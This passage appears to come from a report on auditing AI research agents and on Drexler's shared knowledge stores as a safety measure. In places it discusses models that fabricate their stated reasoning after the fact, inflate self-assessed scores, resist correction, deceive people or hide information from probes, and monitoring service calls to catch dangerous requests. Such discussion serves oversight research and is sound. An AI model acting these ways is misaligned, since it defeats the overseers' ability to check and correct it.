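Even if reports improved, readers would still need a way to check them. In *DeepResearch Bench*, Gemini's reports averaged 111 supported citations, which at its accuracy of 81.4% implies about 137 citations to check. Hirsch and colleagues' annotators needed about ten minutes per sentence, partly because they had to search through all the writer's inputs. At that speed, checking one report would take about 23 hours. If each citation led straight to the relevant sentence and checking it took one minute, the report would take just over two hours.

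Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose building research agents around this kind of checking, which they call claim-level auditability. The system would store a network of sources, reasoning steps and claims, with the relevant excerpt from each source. Each link would be labelled with a relationship, such as "supports" or "contradicts", and each "supports" link would have a strength between 0 and 1.

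They suggest four measures:

- coverage = claims with a complete path back to sources / all claims
- soundness = citations whose support is strong enough / all citations
- contradiction transparency = conflicts between sources that the system reports / all such conflicts
- audit effort = the average time an expert needs to check a claim

The third measure would catch the omission of the bleeding report in the earlier example of two drugs. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of omission as a typical failure of research agents, which may rely on the first or most prominent source instead of resolving a disagreement. Recording conflicts is feasible, since MS-Agent already stores a description of each conflict it detects, the notes involved and how it resolved the disagreement.

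Rasheed and colleagues also say that checking a report should take much less effort than generating it. Taken literally, this standard becomes harder to meet as agents get faster. Perplexity's system took about four minutes per report in the *DRACO* tests, and nobody can check a long report in less time than that. A more useful standard would compare the time needed to check a report with the time a person would need to redo the research.

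### Why a record of actions is not enough

Many systems already log their actions, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has a standard for such records, called PROV. It describes entities (such as documents), the activities that use or produce them, and the agents responsible. For the Space Force claim, a PROV record could show that the search service used three pages to produce an answer, a researcher used the answer to write a note, and the writer used the note to write the report.

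Every entry would be accurate, but none would show that the pages don't mention shared databases. The record connects whole documents, so it can't isolate an error in part of one sentence. It also doesn't distinguish a page that supports the claim from one that contradicts it, since the system used both. PROV is still a sensible foundation, as Rasheed and colleagues accept, because developers can extend it with links between claims and passages.

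An auditor can reconstruct many of a report's evidence links after it is written, if the operator has kept the full text passed between stages. Using logs that contained this text, Hirsch and colleagues' software chose the same supporting sentences as human annotators in 75% of cases. This result suggests that Rasheed and colleagues are only partly right to argue that checking a report afterwards comes too late and can't recover missing reasoning. The auditor still can't recover why the writer chose one source over another.

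### If the same model writes the links

A model that misreads a page can also mark the page as supporting its claim. Rasheed and colleagues note that agents reviewing drafts often see the same evidence as the writer, so they check whether the report is consistent with that evidence and miss earlier mistakes. A reviewer given only the researchers' notes would have approved the Space Force claim.

This objection is not very damaging for "supports" links, because nobody has to trust the model that wrote them. Software can check that the quoted excerpt appears word for word on the page, and a person or a different model can then judge whether the excerpt supports the claim. Different models may make the same mistakes, so people should still check a sample. Even a false link helps an auditor, because it identifies the passage cited as support.

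The objection is stronger for contradictions, because an auditor can't inspect a link that the model never made. If the sources contain five conflicts and the model finds and reports only two, its contradiction transparency is 2/5, or 40%. But if the same model counts the conflicts, it will count only two, and its score will be 100%. Someone else has to search the retrieved pages for conflicts, and even that search would miss a conflicting page that the system never retrieved.

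The recorded reasoning steps are the hardest part to trust because the model may make them up afterwards, as agents may do with the reasons they give for their searches. Even if a reader checks a step and finds the argument valid, the model may not have followed it. Testing that would require changing the evidence and rerunning the later stages, as in the earlier experiments with altered passages. An operator with limited time should therefore start with exact excerpts and an independent search for contradictions, and treat the recorded reasoning as an untested explanation.

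## Shared knowledge stores in designs for AI as services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a future in which advanced AI consists of many services that each do one kind of task, such as translating text, designing circuits or building new services. Drexler calls this Comprehensive AI Services. In later work, he adds that these services could share large external stores of knowledge, so that no single system has to hold all of it. If people could read, edit and restrict those stores, they might correct many AI systems at once without understanding the networks inside them.

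### Older plans for shared knowledge

The idea of a shared knowledge store is older than language models. In *The Next Knowledge Medium* (1986), the computer scientist Mark Stefik proposed a "knowledge medium", a network with partly automated services for producing, distributing and using knowledge. In *Enabling Technology for Knowledge Sharing* (1991), Robert Neches and colleagues set out a research programme to let engineers who built expert systems reuse one another's work, which required common languages and agreed definitions of terms. At the time, engineers wrote the knowledge in each system by hand, as rules and logical statements, and usually started from scratch.

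People could read that knowledge because they had written it, but they had to write all of it. Drexler expects machine learning to produce most of the contents of shared knowledge stores, which would save people that work but may make the contents much harder to read.

### Separating learning from knowledge

Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, considers a hard case in which AI systems can already improve other AI systems, nobody understands their inner workings, and companies will use them anyway. He proposes limiting what these systems know by separating the ability to learn from the results of learning.

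Developers would have a capable AI rewrite an AI system to its minimum description length (MDL), the smallest size at which it can still learn a wide range of subjects. The rewriting would drop vocabulary, for example, because a dictionary takes up a lot of space and is easy to teach later. The small system could not work out the dictionary itself, since logic and mathematics don't determine whether the words should be Chinese or English. Developers would then teach separate copies separate subjects and control what each one receives, which Drexler calls knowledge metering. They could also restart a copy from the same saved state after every task, so that it keeps nothing between tasks.

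An appendix on engineering design describes a system that stores designs so that it can build on its earlier work. Some specialists generate designs, others test them in simulation, and a curator keeps a catalogue of the designs that are new and perform well. The generators can search this catalogue for the next task. If all the specialists restart after each task and forget it, the catalogue contains everything the system has learned since its training, and an engineer could examine it or remove an entry.

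Drexler warns that these techniques can't ensure safety by themselves, because people could combine safe specialists into a risky system.

### Broad knowledge for narrow tasks

Drexler argues that a system can have very broad knowledge and a narrow task. A good translation system, for example, needs knowledge of sport, chemistry and people's motives, but its task is still to turn one text into another. He adds that similar knowledge could create enormous risks in an autonomous company that pursues profit without limits.

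In the 2019 report, Drexler also expects that a system trained with access to an efficient outside resource will not develop the same ability itself if the training penalizes waste. The system then has to call the resource whenever it needs that ability, and people can monitor the calls. For example, a service that organizes food production would normally request help with cooking and delivery, so a request for instructions on synthesizing a neurotoxin and delivering it in food could trigger a warning.

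### Graphs of embeddings

*Language for Intelligent Machines* (Drexler 2021) describes what a shared store might contain, and *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research* (Drexler 2022) connects this to safety. Large language models had memorized the first 824 digits of pi, and Drexler finds it implausible that a trillion-parameter network is the best place to store the 824th digit. He cites Lewis and colleagues' system as an early alternative, along with one from DeepMind that performed about as well as GPT-3 with 1/25 of the parameters. Both systems retrieve ordinary text, which Drexler proposes to upgrade to "quasilinguistic neural representations", or QNRs.

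A QNR is a graph, a set of points joined by links. Each point carries an embedding, and a link can carry a label or an embedding. For the statement that two drugs together cause bleeding, the graph might have a point for each drug and one for bleeding, with links that mark the drugs as the cause and bleeding as the effect. The links are necessary because similarity search finds things that resemble each other but is poorly suited to recording which parts belong together in one statement.

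Drexler argues that QNRs can express everything that language can, and more. An embedding can stand for any word, and also for things that words describe badly, such as a particular face. A graph can represent the grammar of any sentence, and also other structures, such as the interactions among proteins in a yeast cell. He acknowledges that it would take a longer argument to show that QNRs would work much better in practice.

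Converting existing text on this scale looks feasible. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion words, and according to Drexler, Google's translation service was producing more than 30 trillion words a year in 2021. At that rate, translating GPT-3's training text would take less than four days.

### Knowledge that accumulates

In *Large Knowledge Models*, Drexler (2025) adds that AI systems would keep improving the store by comparing overlapping claims, filtering out errors, drawing inferences, and saving the results with a record of sources and reasoning. He describes RAG as a precursor of such stores, and OpenAI's Deep Research as an illustration of how well a model can work from outside information.

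The store would record what people claim to know, together with the evidence, origins and controversies behind each claim. It would include false claims, such as that the Earth is flat, alongside the far larger body of measurements of the Earth's shape. Drexler expects an impartial record of both to favour the truth.

*Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler's review of two years of his essays, places this in his wider plan. He expects new methods to move knowledge out of opaque parameters and into explicit representations that people can update, so that the scope of a model's knowledge no longer depends on its size.

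### The safety argument

Put together, these texts support an argument with three premises:

1. The store holds knowledge in distinct objects, marked with their sources, that people can read.
2. AI services rely on the store, so editing an object corrects the services that use it, whatever their own training taught them.
3. Operators can give each service only the knowledge that its task needs.

Therefore, people can inspect, correct and limit what many AI services know, even if nobody understands the networks inside them.

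Storing knowledge in distinct objects has a clear advantage over storing it in weights, because a person can find one object, check its source and leave the rest alone. How much of an object a person can read depends on the outcome of training. Drexler thinks training will tend to produce units with separate meanings. In the best case, each object closely follows the meaning of a sentence and software can translate it. In the worst case he considers plausible, people could tell that an object is about stars and not molecules, but not what information about stars it contains. An operator could still restrict access by topic, but could not find or correct a false statement.

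If a hundred services use the same false statement from one store, a single edit could correct them all. The correction can come from science or controlled experiments, which Drexler considers safer than having each agent learn by trial and error in the world.

But he points out in a footnote that a system can rely on a store without constantly consulting it, because developers can train the system on the store's contents. This makes common tasks faster, but it also puts the knowledge back into the weights, so a service would keep the store's errors even after someone corrected them there. Operators would have to record which version of the store each service was trained on, and retrain the service after any serious correction. Even a service that does consult the store may answer from its weights instead, as current generators sometimes do.

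Editing facts also does not change a service's goals, so a service with accurate facts could still resist correction or pursue a harmful goal. This matters because Drexler presents editable knowledge as support for corrigibility, which means that an AI system does not interfere when people try to correct it. He suggests that AI systems could also learn models of what people value from history, law, fiction and philosophy, and that agents could use these models to judge their plans. People could then edit a service's model of human values too, but this would help only if the service uses the model to choose actions and cannot rewrite it. The second condition needs attention because Drexler wants machines to write to the store as well as read it.

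**Limiting what each service knows.** According to Drexler, information will be absent from a system's outputs if it was absent from the inputs in both training and use, and the system can't infer it. Letting a hospital's scheduling assistant search only the appointment calendar limits what it retrieves. But if the assistant runs on a general-purpose language model, it still learned a good deal of medicine and chemistry in training.

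Services can also call one another. Drexler argues that limits carry over from one component to the next because a component can't pass on information it doesn't have. For the same reason, an operator has to consider the combined knowledge of all the connected services. Drexler also conceded in 2015 that it may be extraordinarily hard to judge how much a system could infer from samples of informal knowledge about the world.

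Narrow limits on what a service knows may also make it less capable. Drexler expects a system that translates chemistry textbooks to benefit from models trained on mathematics, and he thinks knowledge is best divided along soft boundaries, chosen for efficiency rather than to restrict any part.

### Whether opaque knowledge moves elsewhere

A commenter on the 2022 post, which appeared on a forum for AI safety researchers, doubted that a readable store would make the whole system readable. Left to itself, a learning system would probably represent the world in complicated ways that don't fit a simple graph. If developers force it to use a graph of understandable pieces and it can still do everything it did before, the commenter argued, the obvious inference is that the complicated processing is still happening in the parts they left unconstrained. The more powerful the learning method, the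 harder it would be to stop this. The commenter called this principle "conservation of computation" but accepted that a QNR store could still give people a rough picture of what an AI system knows.

Drexler, in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, answers that where knowledge ends up depends on how engineers distribute computation, information, learning and capacity. He also rejects the idea of a single agent with a single search algorithm. In his design, each service has enough resources for its own task but not vastly more, and gets help from other services with difficult problems. He accepts that agents will need opaque networks to act skilfully and converse fluently, but expects the skills in those networks to complement the shared store, not replace it.

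The reply works better for facts than for skills. A small service has little need to memorize millions of drug interactions if it can look them up quickly and reliably. Experiments give this some support, since models trained to look facts up keep fewer of them in their weights, though none of these models is large. But a service also has to decide which entries matter, how far to trust them and what to do next. That judgment comes from training, and adding facts to a store can't replace it. How much the store helps with safety therefore depends on whether the danger comes from the service's knowledge or its skills. Moving knowledge of how to make a toxin to a restricted store would help, but if the concern is that a service plans well and might deceive people, most of the relevant ability would probably stay in the network.

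### Text or embeddings

Text has drawbacks as a way to store knowledge for machines. A model has to reconstruct the meaning every time it reads a passage, and putting ideas into words loses information, which Drexler compares to the error from rounding a number. A word chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most about 16 bits of information. An embedding of 768 16-bit numbers can hold 12,288 bits, although a model would not use all of them for meaning.

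This advantage makes the store harder to check, because a translation into text leaves out more as embeddings improve on text. If embeddings can express more than text, different embeddings must sometimes have the same translation. Two embeddings might both translate to "These drugs are usually safe together", while a service that uses them treats the risk as 1% for one and 10% for the other. A reviewer who approves the sentence doesn't know which embedding it stands for. Editing has the reverse problem, because a person writes one sentence and software has to choose among many embeddings that fit it.

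In a comment on messages between AI systems, Drexler wrote that capable systems could probably explain their messages to people, whether the messages consisted of words or vectors. He thought this was worth pursuing but unwise to rely on. He also agreed that people may not be able to interpret a message even if it uses the forms of human language.

Engineers could at least test an opaque representation for particular contents. Drexler suggests training a second network to extract a certain kind of information from it. If the network succeeds, the information is there, and if it fails, the information is probably absent, unless a system has deliberately hidden it.

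For subjects such as drug interactions or company policy, it seems better to keep text as the authoritative record and treat embeddings as a working copy that software can rebuild from it. This gives up some of what Drexler wants, because ideas that are hard to put into words would have no readable original. That matters more for images and proteins than for most of what people now put in document stores.

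### When meanings drift

Another commenter pointed out that neither the 2021 paper nor the 2022 post mentions drift, although meanings change over time in both human languages and neural networks. For example, "planet" included Pluto until 2006. A reader who can see that an article was written in 2005 can allow for the change.

Embeddings can drift because the concepts they represent change or because the coordinate system does. In a store shared by many organizations, services might switch to new embedding models at different times. The same vector could then represent different things in different services, and nothing would alert their operators to the mismatch.

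Source annotations offer a partial remedy, since software could go back to the original documents and convert them again. But AI systems would also have drawn new conclusions from the old objects, and someone would have to redo or recheck those.

### One store or many

Drexler says there will be many stores, some of them private, in response to the concern that a single store for every service would be a single point of failure. He sees this diversity as an advantage, and expects the stores to agree on most facts because they describe the same world. He notes that language models from American, European and Chinese companies already give similar answers to most factual questions.

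Agreement between knowledge stores is less reassuring if they copied the same sources. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* depends on competing planners, critics and monitors to catch one another's mistakes, so that no component is critical. Suppose three services check 10,000 false claims, and each misses 10% of them independently. All three would miss about 10. Now suppose 200 of the claims come from an error in a store that all three rely on. All three would miss those 200 as well, so about 210 would get through. Using three stores would solve this only if their owners had gathered the knowledge separately.

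Having many stores also weakens the case for correction by editing. If a false claim is in ten stores, ten owners have to correct it, and some may be slow or disagree. Source records would help, because whoever finds an error could notify every store that used the same document. The best arrangement probably differs by subject. A company's refund policy needs one authoritative record, while a disputed scientific question benefits from several independent ones.

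### How much of this exists

RAG systems already include several parts of the proposal:

| Part of the proposal | Present RAG systems |
|---|---|
| Searchable knowledge outside the model | Yes |
| Several services using one store | Yes, for example the public web or a company's documents |
| Sources attached to knowledge | Yes, but usually whole documents and not single statements |
| Separate access for each service | Yes for retrieval, but not for what the model learned in training |
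| One edit that corrects every service | Often, unless a service answers from memory or another copy |
| Knowledge stored as graphs of embeddings | Generally no, since embeddings help find text and the generator then reads the text |
| A store that AI systems keep checking and extending | Only in limited forms |

Drexler says that QNRs are not sharply distinct from methods already in use, and companies do search billions of embeddings. But searching embeddings is much easier than using them as the main record of what a civilization knows, which the systems described earlier don't attempt.

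The largest missing part would check and extend the store. A research agent usually writes its report and starts again from the sources for the next question. If it saved its conclusions, other agents could use them instead of repeating the work, but errors would spread too. The invented plan for Space Force databases passed through three stages of one system, and in a shared store it could have become a source for later reports. A chain of ten inferences, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, is right as a whole only about 60% of the time. Drexler would counter this by keeping every inference traceable and looking for agreement among unrelated sources. Before anyone relies on such a store, its builders would need to show that this checking removes errors faster than new inferences add them.
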